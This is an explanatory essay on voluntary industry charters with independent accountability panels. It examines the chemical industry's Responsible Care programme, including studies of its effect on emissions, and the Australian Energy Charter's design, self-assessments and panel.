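# Voluntary industry charters with independent accountability panels, from chemicals and energy to frontier AI

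## How a voluntary charter with an independent panel works

An industry charter is a written set of shared commitments that firms in one industry, called signatories, choose to sign. Under some charters, signatories are also asked to rate their own progress, publish the rating and submit it to an independent panel. The panel's members come from outside the signatories, and they judge the signatories' performance against the charter and report on it. Chemical makers, oil companies, paper producers and energy suppliers have adopted voluntary codes or charters, most of them without such a panel. Frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, have more recently made their own voluntary commitments.

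Charters tend to appear in industries that the public distrusts. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had a code of environmental management, mostly in industries that the public thought untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The Energy Charter (2019), the founding text of an Australian scheme, opens by admitting that energy costs had risen over the past decade and that confidence in energy businesses had eroded. A charter is therefore meant both to improve what firms do and to convince sceptical outsiders that they have improved. Most arguments about charters start from the fact that a firm can convince outsiders without improving.

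### One year under a charter

The Australian scheme took effect in January 2019, and its early years show the whole yearly cycle. In 2025, the scheme dropped one part of that cycle, the compulsory standalone disclosure report, according to SA Power Networks' *Energy Charter Disclosure Report*.

The Energy Charter had five one-sentence principles, such as a promise to improve energy affordability for customers. Each principle came with more specific actions that firms reported on, for instance that the board should actively oversee the company's culture. The charter's commitments were meant to go beyond legal compliance, which it treated as the minimum. Each company could decide who its "customer" was, since a gas pipeline and a household retailer serve different people, and the charter did not prescribe particular initiatives.

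Each firm then judged its own progress. Firms usually do this through a maturity self-assessment, rating their own practices on a scale from basic to advanced. The Australian Department of Finance's *Australian Government Regulator Maturity Model* (2025), for example, which was written for public regulators rather than companies, describes four levels: Emerging, Developing, Embedded and Leading. A regulator is at the Emerging level on risk targeting if its enforcement strategies do not align with its functions and its resources are not allocated in proportion to the areas of highest risk. Such a scale gives an organisation a next level to aim for and lets readers compare one year with another, but the organisation still chooses its own rating. The Australian energy companies were slow to build their scale. A consultation draft from The Energy Charter (2018) already had a section on a maturity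 model, yet after the panel's first review the signatories were still promising to develop the framework.

Each firm then published a disclosure under an "if not, why not" rule, which required it to meet each principle or explain publicly why it had not. The rule suits an industry whose members do very different work. For example, a pipeline company with no household customers can skip a commitment about household bills and give that as the reason. But a firm can also skip a commitment because it is expensive, and the only check is how readers judge its explanation.

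In 2020 the Energy Charter's panel included the heads of Australia's main welfare council and of an energy users' association, as Energy Magazine's *Public feedback sought on Energy Charter industry disclosures* (2020) reported. Both spoke for people who pay energy bills. For its second annual assessment, according to the signatory Essential Energy (2020), the panel reviewed the company's disclosure statement, spent time with chief executives from across the sector and took submissions from individuals and stakeholder groups at national forums. The evidence came from the firms or from people who deal with them. None of these steps involved inspecting a firm's records, so the assessment fell well short of an audit.

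The panel's report included recommendations. Powerlink's *Energy Charter* (2020), an electricity transmission company's summary of one such report, says the panel wanted to see senior managers' pay linked to customer satisfaction and asked firms to show how customer feedback had led them to fix something. After the first report, the chair of the signatories' council of chief executives welcomed the recommendations and said the companies were determined to act on them, according to Energy Magazine's *Energy Charter's first independent review leads to clear recommendations*. The panel could then use the following year's disclosures to check whether they had.

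The panel was not responsible for making signatories disclose. AGL's *We can achieve more together* (2019), a participating company's account of the plan, lists only reviewing disclosures and producing an annual evaluation report as the panel's tasks. Energy Consumers Australia (2021) noted in its comments to the panel that one signatory submitted no disclosure report in 2021.

### What sets the model apart

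Several other arrangements go by the name of self-regulation, or sit close to it.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a firm that dislikes the rules can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's private policy | The firm | The firm | Rewrite them |
| Trade association code without outside checks | The association, through a board of member executives | Each member, reporting to the association | Leave the association |
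| Charter with an independent panel | The signatories together, sometimes after consulting their critics | An outside panel, largely from what signatories disclose | Leave the charter |
| Self-regulation required by statute | An industry or professional body with legal powers | That body, under a public authority | Leave the trade |
| Government regulation | A legislature or public agency | Public inspectors | Lobby, or go to court |

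The last column matters most. Most American brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules and fines its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A broker that resigns has to stop dealing with the public, while an energy company that resigns from a charter can go on selling energy. Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that a firm can escape any punishment by leaving if participation is voluntary.

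An independent panel does not change that, but it adds an outside opinion, which makes it harder for a signatory to claim progress it has not made. A trade association code may have no outside review. In the early years of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, each company assessed itself and sent the result to the association.

### Why rivals sign

A charter asks competitors to spend money on something that also benefits their rivals. The usual explanation for why they agree is shared reputation, the part of a firm's public standing that rises and falls with the conduct of its whole industry. Neighbours, customers and legislators rarely know how well a particular factory manages its risks, so they judge the industry as a whole, often by its worst member. Nash writes that after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in March 1989, public regard fell for the entire oil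 industry, not only for Exxon, and in 1990 the American Petroleum Institute launched an environmental code.

A well-run company might try to set itself apart from badly run ones by publishing its own good figures. Lenox doubts that this works, because outsiders have nothing to compare the figures with, and activists may even target the company that released them because it is the one they can scrutinise. So the well-run company needs the badly run ones to improve, or at least needs the public to associate it with them less. There is some evidence that self-regulation can weaken this association. Barnett and King found that a self-regulatory institution reduced the spillovers from its participants to the broader industry.

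Some risky industries do not have this problem. Drug makers had no plans for a code when Nash wrote, although a 1998 study estimated that side effects of drugs killed more than 100,000 Americans a year. She argues that this is because patients feel the benefit of a medicine themselves. Chemicals, oil and wood pulp mostly go to other manufacturers, so the public hears about spills but does not use the products directly. A few very large firms also dominate these industries. Each has such a large stake in its industry's reputation that paying for a charter can make sense even if other firms contribute nothing.

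The threat of regulation is the other motive. Firms that fear a costly law may sign hoping to show legislators that they can police themselves. But the law would apply to the whole industry, so every firm would benefit from avoiding it, even those that did not sign. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, point out that each firm would therefore prefer the others to do the work.

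### Free riding and adverse selection

That problem is free riding, which means benefiting from a charter's good reputation without bearing the cost of complying with it. A small chemical maker free rides if it spends nothing on safety while legislators, impressed by the large companies' safety efforts, drop a bill that would have covered every company.

Adverse selection is the tendency of a scheme with weak checks to attract the poor performers who gain most from its label. A company with leaking tanks might sign a charter so that its lawyers could present membership as proof of due care after an accident.

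Lenox sorts firms by whether they join a scheme and whether they actually restrain themselves. Leaders do both, and free riders, in his narrower use of the term, do neither. Laggards join without restraining themselves, while "loners" restrain themselves without joining, sometimes to avoid being associated with worse firms. Laggards and free riders call for different remedies. Signatories can monitor members and expel laggards, but they can do very little about firms that never signed, because antitrust law forbids competitors to act together against an outsider. A government could help by rewarding signatories, with easier permits for example, but Lenox adds that this makes sense only if the scheme has already dealt with its laggards. Otherwise the government would also reward firms that joined without restraining themselves.

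A third difficulty is moral hazard. A firm may join in good faith and then reduce its efforts because membership has removed the pressure on it.

### Two views of self-regulation

Scholars disagree about how much these dangers weaken a charter in practice. Some argue that a charter can change conduct without formal punishment. Gunningham and Rees, two scholars of regulation, argue that industry self-regulation can be an effective and efficient means of social control, at least in some contexts, and that economists have largely ignored it because they study individuals rather than groups.

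King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how a voluntary code might influence companies without formal penalties. Peers can apply pressure, since a chief executive whose company compares poorly in a closed meeting of other chief executives will be uncomfortable. A code can also shift norms. If it makes manufacturers answerable for their products after they leave the factory, managers may in time come to see that as part of their job. Firms also copy one another, and a workshop on cutting waste can spread money-saving techniques that firms will adopt without any threat.

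The opposing view is that a charter without sanctions shelters opportunists. A sanction is a penalty that a signatory faces for breaking the charter, such as publicity, higher insurance premiums or expulsion. King and Lenox call this shelter a "smoke screen". Without a common code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something about each firm from its response. A common code makes the firms look alike, but this shelters opportunists only while outsiders cannot find out how a member really behaves.

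The two views are closer than they sound. The optimists need somebody to measure performance as much as the sceptics do, because peer pressure works only if the peers know who is lagging. Copying spreads practices that pay for themselves, which are the ones an industry least needs a charter to promote. Several groups famous for policing themselves also used hard penalties. Lenox mentions New England lobstermen who cut the buoys from the traps of anyone who overfished, and eleventh-century Mediterranean traders who ostracised cheats. Modern companies are not allowed to destroy a rival's property or organise a boycott.

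King and Lenox tested the two views on emissions data from Responsible Care and found mostly support for the sceptics, though they caution that this is a single case. They also suggest a reason that would apply well beyond chemicals. Fishermen who limit their catch protect the fish they live on, but a chemical company that limits its pollution protects its industry's reputation, which the industry can also protect by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution.

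### Five questions to put to any scheme

If charters can go either way, the design has to make the difference. Five questions bring out the parts of it that matter.

1. *Who checks?* Nash arranges the possibilities on a scale that starts with firms monitoring themselves, passes through voluntary verification by peers and mandatory verification by third parties, and ends with public review. Third-party verification is a check of a firm's claims by someone who is neither the firm nor its trade association. King and Lenox want outsiders in this role for two reasons: to keep the assessment unbiased, and to stop members from using sanctions against one another for commercial advantage.

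2. *What can they see?* Independence is worth little to a checker who sees only what the firm chooses to show. The IEA's *Pledges to Progress 2025* (2025), from the International Energy Agency, assesses 116 oil and gas companies on 25 points against a voluntary decarbonisation charter, but it relies on the companies' own public reporting and makes no claim to measure environmental performance. Even a visit to the site may not settle much. Some of the verifiers in Nash confirmed that a company had a written plan for chemical transport accidents and did not ask whether the plan worked.

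3. *What becomes public?* A thorough check can still leave everyone outside the company in the dark. In the chemical industry codes that Nash examined, the firm owned the verifier's report and decided who would read it, and no American trade association at that time required members to publish the results.

4. *What does a breach cost?* The answer may be a guilty conscience, a difficult conversation with peers, expulsion, public exposure or a fine. Fines are rare, because a trade association that imposes them risks trouble under antitrust law. Expulsion hurts only if membership was worth something, to customers or insurers for instance.

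5. *Who stands behind the scheme in law?* A legal backstop is a public authority that can compel or punish where a voluntary scheme fails. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists outside coercion among the marks of effective programmes, whether it comes from campaigning organisations or from the threat of government regulation. Those two are not equally strong, since a campaign can embarrass a company but cannot close its plant. The operators of American nuclear power stations, who inspect one another through an industry institute, work under a public regulator that can.

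## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's charter on health, safety and the environment. Canadian producers started it in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted some version of it (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). It is one of the few charters whose effect on conduct outsiders can measure. American law requires factories to report their toxic releases every year, so researchers can compare companies that signed with those that did not.

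### How the programme began

Until the 1970s chemical makers attracted little public attention. In 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin over the surrounding countryside, and two years later toxic waste was discovered beneath a housing development at Love Canal, in New York State. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association responded in 1979 with a one-page statement of good intentions. The statement was not binding, and it still took four years for a dozen members to agree to sign it. When the association then asked every member's senior executives to sign, several companies balked. Their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement as the standard for deciding whether a company had taken proper care before an accident.

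The hesitation ended after a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. An opinion poll the same year showed widespread distrust of the industry among Canadians, and the association made the statement a condition of membership. Dow's Canadian company had already learned that it could do little about its reputation alone. Its polling in the early 1980s showed that people living within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged Dow by the industry as a whole. The federal government was also reviewing its law on toxic substances, and the producers hoped that voluntary action would prevent strict rules.

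Those pressures existed in most industrial countries, so they do not explain why the programme started in Canada. Moffet and colleagues give most of the credit to a few chief executives and to the association's president, Jean Bélanger, a former civil servant who understood that the industry had to recover its credibility before it could influence policy. The Canadian industry was also small, which made it easier for a few leaders to persuade the others.

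King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later renamed the American Chemistry Council) ratified their own version of Responsible Care in October 1989. The association required all of its roughly 180 member firms, which made most of the industry's output, to take part.

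### What the codes required

The Canadian association turned its one-page statement into six codes of practice with 152 elements. The codes covered emergency response and relations with neighbours, research, manufacturing, transport, distribution, and hazardous waste. Specialists from member companies wrote the drafts and took them to a National Advisory Panel of twelve unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates. Each code went through six or seven drafts before the panel and the association's board were satisfied. New members had three years to put all 152 elements in place.

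The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified the procedures and specialists a company needed but set no level of performance. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by redesigning its production process, phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices. The American association began only in 1999 to require each member to set at least one performance goal and publish its progress every year, and even then the member chose the goal.

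A company could therefore comply fully with the code while its emissions stayed where they were.

### How members rated their own progress

Each American member sent the association an annual self-assessment signed by its chief executive. An association publication told companies to "move at the pace that's right for them", provided they reported continued progress. In Australia, which adopted the programme in 1989, the industry council sent out the forms and chased companies that failed to return them, but it did not verify the answers. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), a study of the programme mainly in Australia, compares this to letting companies grade their own exam papers.

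Companies reported good progress in adopting the codes. The Canadian association reported that its members had put about 90% of the code elements in place by the end of 1992 and about 96% a year later. Australian companies reported about 40% compliance with the first four codes within one to two years, and their council expected full compliance within three. Gunningham advises caution because some rating categories were ambiguous enough for a company to choose a flattering one. Even honest answers would have shown only how much of the code a company had adopted, and readers could not have worked out from that whether its plants had become cleaner.

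The American programme's slogan was "Don't trust us, track us". In 1992 Union Carbide's chief executive, Robert Kennedy, admitted that outsiders who tried to track the companies did not like their reports, which used different formats, databases, periods and definitions. He wanted uniform standards that an independent checker could apply plant by plant, much as auditors check a company's accounts.

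A poor rating had few consequences for an American member. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but when King and Lenox wrote, about a decade after the launch, it had expelled nobody for that reason. It had recently begun to contact slow members and offer them help.

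### What the American advisory panel could do

The American association set up a Public Advisory Panel in 1989 and advertised it as proof that the public had a direct part in shaping the programme. Ernest Partridge, a writer on environmental ethics, joined the panel in 1994 and later described its work in *Corporate Self-Regulation*. He writes as a critic who came to favour government regulation, but he is generous to many of the people he met.

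The panel brought together scholars, engineers, scientists, environmental and consumer activists and community leaders. At first it met four times a year, usually for three days, and toured chemical plants. Its members could talk for hours without anyone from the industry present. Every year they wrote a letter that the association printed in its annual report, and one of them addressed the association's annual meeting. They used the letters and speeches to object to the industry's lobbying, including the help its officials reportedly gave congressional leaders in rewriting the Clean Water Act.

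The panel had no further powers. The association set its agenda, picked the speakers, and chose new members without consulting existing ones. Plant managers led the tours. The panel had professional facilitators, whose integrity Partridge praises, but no research staff or budget of its own, so it had no regular way to check what the association and plant managers told it. It learned about the Clean Water Act from outside sources.

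From 1997 the association cut the panel's meetings to three a year, of two days each. It brought the panel fewer proposals to comment on and more decisions it had already made. In 2000 these included a new name for the association and a new slogan, and the panel's response to the slogan was close to derision. That October the association told the panel that it was reconsidering the arrangement. In December it telephoned the members to say that the panel would close, and they met for the last time in June 2001. A successor body, the Leadership Dialogue, lasted until 2006.

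Partridge notes that the phone call came a couple of days after the Supreme Court settled the presidential election in favour of George W. Bush. He suspects that the association would have kept its critics if Al Gore had won and regulation had become more likely. He admits that this is speculation, and the timing is his only evidence. His other explanation is that the executives who had founded the programme were retiring and their successors cared less about it. Either way, the association could close the panel whenever it liked, without giving a reason.

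The panels in Canada and Australia achieved more. The Canadian panel recommended outside checks on compliance and a stronger public right to information, and the industry association adopted both. The Australian panel made substantial changes to draft codes, and as of 1994 the industry had not rejected its views. Both panels had influence because the associations still needed them to make new rules credible. But the Australian panel's views were not binding, and critics of the Canadian panel complained that companies did not have to act on its advice.

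### Who joined, and whether they polluted less

King and Lenox conducted the first large test of the American programme, using the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of emissions that factories must report. They studied 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began. The number of these firms in the programme rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The members were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

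King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because the inventory includes both phosgene, a chemical weapon, and food colouring, and simply adding up pounds of emissions would have been misleading. Each chemical's weight was the inverse of the quantity whose accidental release a company must report to the authorities. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. To get a facility's total for the year, they multiplied the pounds emitted of each chemical by its weight and added the results.

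They also had to allow for the fact that big plants emit more than small ones, and that makers of synthetic fibres emit more than makers of industrial gases. For every branch of the industry and every year, they calculated what a facility with a given number of employees would be expected to emit:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A positive score meant that the facility was dirtier than expected for its size and products. A firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size, and its relative improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next.

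King and Lenox found that large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms with well-known names (measured by whether business students recognised them) were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted heavily for their branch were also more likely to belong, as were firms in heavily polluting branches.

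The evidence for adverse selection in Responsible Care is weaker than it seems. Most members did not seek out the programme, because they already belonged to the trade association when it made participation compulsory. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left. The programme may have inherited a membership of big, dirty companies.

The table gives the main result, the estimated difference between members and non-members in yearly relative improvement after 1990. A negative value means that members improved more slowly.

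| Comparison by King and Lenox, 1990–1996 | Firms | Facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Members against non-members, allowing for size, visibility and other measured traits | −0.045 (statistically significant) | −0.021 (statistically significant) |
| The same, also allowing for fixed differences between individual firms or facilities | −0.070 (not significant) | −0.009 (not significant) |

The effects are small. A firm's relative improvement typically differed from the average by about 0.4, roughly nine times the first figure in the table. The second row controls for any lasting differences between member firms and others that the data do not record. That estimate relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were too few of them to make it precise. King and Lenox therefore describe the evidence that members did worse as weak, but they are more confident that members did no better.

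A second comparison covered total emissions over the whole decade. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate barely rose. This result held after controlling for fixed differences between firms. It did not depend on the few firms that changed membership status, since most members had records from before and after the programme began.

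The cause of the gap is less clear. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted campaigners' and neighbours' attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look more polluting at the start, or they may already have made the cheap reductions. The models account for less than a tenth of the variation in improvement, because emissions often stay level for years and then drop when a company installs new equipment.

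### Comparing similar plants

Because companies choose whether to join, comparing members with other firms can make the programme look better or worse than it is. Firms that join because they find pollution hard to reduce and want help will lag behind others even if the programme is useful. A useless programme will look effective if firms join because they were going to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise the earlier study on this ground in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They also doubt some of its data on plant size, which relied on a figure for yearly changes in output that factories reported inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

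To address this, they looked for instruments, which are facts that make a firm more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. Suppose Dow is under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and when Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect emissions in Louisiana, so if emissions there change, the programme is the likelier cause.

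This method does not work for firms with only one plant, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used three other instruments: whether the firm belonged to the trade association before the programme existed, whether it had been a member the year before, and how many plants in its branch belonged to members. These helped them compare members' plants with non-members' plants that were similar in size, products and neighbourhood.

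The method assumes that what engineers learn from cutting emissions in New Jersey does not make it much cheaper to do the same in Louisiana, although large companies do share such lessons. Last year's membership is an even more doubtful instrument, because whatever led a firm to both join and pollute last year probably still affects it. The instruments passed the usual statistical tests, but, as the two economists acknowledge, passing does not prove that an instrument is valid.

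Their working paper covered 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. It measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, using the number of employees as a proxy for output. Membership appeared to raise this figure by about 5% on average, but the margin of error ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, so the true effect could have been zero. Without the correction for firms' choice to join, the estimate was almost five times as large. Most of the apparent harm in that simpler comparison therefore came from existing differences between firms that joined and firms that did not.

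The figure of 7 to 9% often cited with this working paper comes from a different calculation, in which the two economists let the effect vary over time. They estimated a rise of 7% for 1990 to 1995. Using shorter periods, they found rises of 9% for 1990 to 1992 and 1999 to 2001, and smaller, statistically insignificant rises in between. Even the larger estimates were significant only at the loosest conventional level.

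The 2013 version reports a much stronger result. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable non-members' plants, while pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. This version covered more plants (3,278, belonging to 1,759 firms). The 15.9% is also an average for the whole period and refers to the amount of pollution, whereas the 7 to 9% refers to air pollution per employee in particular years.

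The published estimate for pollution intensity is nearly as high, at 15.1%, so the different measure is not the main reason for the gap. This estimate is above the entire range that the working paper gave as likely. An estimate that changes this much between versions deserves some caution. However, neither research team found, in any version, that membership reduced pollution on average.

The average could still hide some companies that cut pollution. Dawson and Segerson had argued in theory that a core of firms might do so to keep a voluntary scheme going while others free-rode. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such a core in their working paper and found that the programme significantly reduced pollution intensity at only about 1% of members' plants. The effect varied little with plant or firm size, but it did vary with past pollution. The dirtiest plants seem to have benefited somewhat,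 perhaps from the advice of better-run companies, while cleaner plants were more likely to take advantage of the label and let their performance slip.

The two economists mention two possible reasons why joining a pollution programme would lead a company to pollute more. Regulators may have inspected members less often, or managers may have felt that joining entitled them to relax elsewhere. The study was not designed to explain the increase.

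### Accidents are a separate question

Responsible Care was a response to the Bhopal accident, but both research teams measured routine emissions. A company could make another Bhopal much less likely without changing its routine emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raise the possibility that plant managers put the code on process safety ahead of the one on pollution. A poor result on emissions therefore does not show that the programme failed on safety.

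Accidents are also harder to study. They are rare, so a plant with a clean record may be safe or just lucky, and King and Lenox excluded them for this reason. In the industry's own records, Canadian members reported fewer workplace injuries through the 1990s, and fewer and less severe transport incidents. Partridge saw similar American statistics and had no reason to doubt them. But these figures cover only members, and safety may have improved at other companies too. A union leader at Dow Canada said in 1995 that the programme had brought no great change, only an evolution in how people understood safety.

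### What changed when outsiders began to check

The Canadian association introduced outside verification in 1994, after members of its advisory panel and other critics pressed for it. In the trial version that Gunningham describes, a team of two people with long experience in the industry and two outsiders, one of them preferably from the local community, visited each company. The team first asked the chief executive how he knew that his company was following the codes, then tested the answer by tracing it through the organisation. In the final version, the team interviewed managers, suppliers, customers and neighbours, read documents and visited sites. By about 2000, every member except the newest had at least begun the process, and the association required members to repeat it every three years.

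Visits by verification teams were an advance on a signed form. A chief executive can tick a box about emergency planning without much thought, but it is harder to do so when a neighbour of the plant will come and ask about the plan. The teams looked for a sound management system, with internal audits and a way to follow up problems, but they did not measure pollution. Moffet and colleagues found some of the teams' criteria vague and subjective. The teams also included experts from the industry, so they were not as independent as licensed financial auditors.

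Failure also had somewhat more serious consequences in Canada. Chief executives met every quarter in regional groups to compare their progress and press those who lagged to improve. According to the association's vice-president for the programme, two members had left over Responsible Care by the late 1990s. The association asked one to leave because it had not done the required work with the public, and the other left over a disagreement about advertising.

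The association did not automatically expel members that broke the law. Tioxide was a member in 1995 when it received the largest penalty yet imposed under Canada's federal environmental legislation. The association treated a violation as a "red flag" and considered each case on its merits. Keeping an offender damaged the programme's credibility, but expelling it meant giving up any influence over a company that could still disgrace the industry.

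The strongest pressure may have come from the courts. Under most Canadian environmental law, a company that has caused a prohibited harm can escape liability by showing that it took proper care, and judges look at what is normal in the industry to decide what that means. As Responsible Care became normal, a chemical company that quit would have found its decision hard to explain to a judge. The legal risk that had frightened the lawyers in the early 1980s had become a reason to stay. The legal benefit of staying was uncertain, though. When an Alberta court approved a settlement with Prospec Chemicals in 1996, the company had to obtain certification under ISO 14001, a general international standard for environmental management, rather than under Responsible Care.

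The American association moved more slowly. In 1993 it decided to add third-party verification and said it might make audits compulsory within two or three years, but it did not introduce compulsory certification until 2002. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data end in 2001, so their results describe the programme before certification, and they left the effect of certification for later research. Their findings are a reason to distrust self-rating, but do not show that an outside certifier would have solved the problem. The Canadian experience suggests that the effect of certification depends heavily on whether the certifier examines emissions or only the procedures for managing them.

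### The industry's figures and its critics

Chemical companies could respond to the studies by pointing to large reductions in pollution. Canadian members cut their combined emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. They cut known carcinogens by 72% and heavy metals in water by 74%. The most favourable US figures come from two of the industry's critics, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, who note that average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% at other plants.

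These figures are consistent with the finding that membership did not help. The average for a group of chemical plants depends heavily on its few dirtiest plants, and members owned more than their share of those. If a few of these plants install new equipment, the group's average drops steeply even if the typical member does nothing. When the two economists compared plants of the same kind, the members' advantage disappeared.

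The Canadian totals also do not isolate the effect of Responsible Care. During the same years, the federal government began to require emissions reports, sponsored a separate voluntary programme on toxic substances and set legal limits on some chemicals, such as those that damage the ozone layer. Moffet and colleagues accept that these measures contributed. The officials and environmental advocates they interviewed nevertheless agreed with the industry that Responsible Care had helped every member improve, not only the leaders. The claim is plausible, since large companies did teach smaller ones how to control emissions. But it is almost impossible to test, because the association's members had more than 90% of Canada's chemical manufacturing capacity and there were hardly any other companies to compare them with.

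The American studies did have a comparison group, but the programme may have affected it. If Responsible Care led to cheaper ways of cutting pollution and non-members copied them, the whole industry would have become cleaner, and comparing members with non-members would miss that improvement. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger think the concern is limited, because members should have benefited most from any shared knowledge. But King and Lenox found that non-members began improving faster after 1990, so the programme may still have affected them.

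Critics also objected that the associations running Responsible Care lobbied against regulation and used the programme as an argument against it. In Australia, the government proposed rules that would have given workers standard information on hazardous substances. According to government sources cited by Gunningham, the industry council persuaded the responsible agency to make providing this information voluntary. The council then offered to run the information service itself and to release the data only in confidence to emergency services, poison centres and safety authorities, although its own code at the time promised communities a right to know. In Canada, the producers' association had long said that voluntary programmes need a government willing to regulate, yet it opposed parts of a bill that would have strengthened the government's power to do so.

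Responsible Care had not won back public trust by the end of the 1990s. A 1999 survey for the Canadian association found that people valued the industry's products and jobs but thought it did no better than a fair job of limiting risks to health and the environment. Even within the industry, 35% of workers did not know what Responsible Care was, according to a 1995 survey by the American association.

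Readers of the programme's own reports could not have learned how members compared with other companies. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, where companies publish less than American chemical makers are required to.

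## The Energy Charter in Australia

The Energy Charter is a voluntary code that Australian gas and electricity companies launched in January 2019. (The Energy Charter Treaty, an international agreement on energy investment, is unrelated.) The Charter's signatories reported on their own progress each year to the Independent Accountability Panel.

The charter grew out of distrust over rising bills rather than a disaster like Bhopal. It has a principle on safe supply, but it mainly concerns customer service: bills, debt, outages and complaints. It therefore offers little evidence on whether a panel can restrain companies that take catastrophic risks. No controlled study seems to have tested whether signatories treated customers better than other energy companies did. The charter's history is useful mainly for showing how such a panel worked and how the panel lost its central role after three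 annual reviews.

### How the companies wrote it

In Australia, generators produce electricity, network companies carry it over transmission lines and local wires, and retailers sell it to households and bill them. Retailers compete for customers, but a network company is usually the only one in its area, and every five years it submits its plans and proposed charges to the Australian Energy Regulator. In 2018 the chief executives of fifteen companies from across this supply chain agreed to write a common charter, reasoning that no one part of the industry could fix customers' problems alone.

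In the consultation draft it published that September, The Energy Charter thanked a group of energy users for their "forthright" comments. The group included the national welfare council, the Consumer Action Law Centre and the chemical makers' association, Chemistry Australia, which represented large customers. Energy Consumers Australia, the national consumer advocate, advised the companies throughout.

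Some promises became weaker between the draft and the first edition, adopted in January 2019. The draft said that boards and managers "must" lead a customer-focused culture, while the first edition said they "should". The draft aimed for tangible improvements in price, and the first edition for improvements in affordability. Affordability is broader, since a company can also improve it by helping people use less energy, but an outsider can check a price more easily.

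The "if not, why not" rule changed in the same way. In the draft, a company that had not reported on a principle "will explain why", and in the final version it "should". Neither version required a company to explain poor performance on a principle it had reported on, so it was up to the panel to ask.

Seventeen companies signed the Energy Charter at its launch (Iannunzio, 2019, *World-first Energy Charter launched*). They included generators, network companies and the large retailers AGL, Origin and EnergyAustralia.

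### A panel that the signatories paid for

Energy Consumers Australia asked a consultant, Phil Khoury, how outsiders might hold the companies to account. The draft drew on his advice and proposed a part-time panel of three to five people: a chair of high standing, one nominee each for household and business customers, an expert on the energy industry and possibly one more expert. An existing independent organisation would host the panel, lend it staff and agree on its members with the charter's governing body. The signatories would pay all the costs.

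According to AGL, Energy Consumers Australia was to host the Energy Charter's accountability panel in 2019, so the companies did not have sole control of it at the start. As designed, this arrangement was better than the American chemical industry's panel, which had no research staff and for which the trade association chose the members.

Under the draft, the panel would identify good performance and suggest improvements rather than focus on "box ticking" compliance. The draft did not propose giving the panel power to demand documents, or penalising companies that ignored its advice.

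Utility Magazine's *Independent Accountability Panel to review Australian energy businesses* (2019) lists the first panel's four members: Wendy Craik (chair), Philip Weickhardt, Cassandra Goldie of the welfare council and Andrew Richards of the Energy Users Association. Goldie and Richards stayed on for the 2020 to 2022 term under a new chair, Clare Petre, a former energy and water ombudsman in New South Wales. The signatories' council of chief executives announced these appointments, according to ESD News' *Energy Charter announces 2020-2022 Independent Accountability Panel*.

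The members knew the industry and had spent years arguing with it on behalf of customers, so they were unlikely to be easily impressed. But they came from a few organisations involved with the charter. The welfare council and the Energy Users Association had both helped to shape the charter that Goldie and Richards then applied. Petre had been a director of Energy Consumers Australia, which advised on the charter, hosted the panel and sent it submissions. In 2021 the Energy Users Association made a submission to the panel while its own chief executive was a member. *EUAA Submission* (Wood, 2021) calls the association a strong supporter of the charter and praises the quality of that year's disclosures, but this praise carries less weight than an outsider's would.

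### What a company disclosed

The draft also gave new signatories three months to publish a maturity assessment. Each company would use agreed criteria to rate itself on a scale, then say which level it intended to reach, by when and how. It would publish another assessment with its first disclosure in September 2019. The dated targets would have improved on the self-ratings in Responsible Care, because a company that missed its target would have had to admit it the following year or explain a new one.

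The draft did not define the levels or the criteria, and Powerlink reported that the chief executives' council was still promising a framework after the panel's first report. The companies therefore seem to have written their first disclosures without a finished common scale. Readers could see how each company judged its own performance but could not rank the companies.

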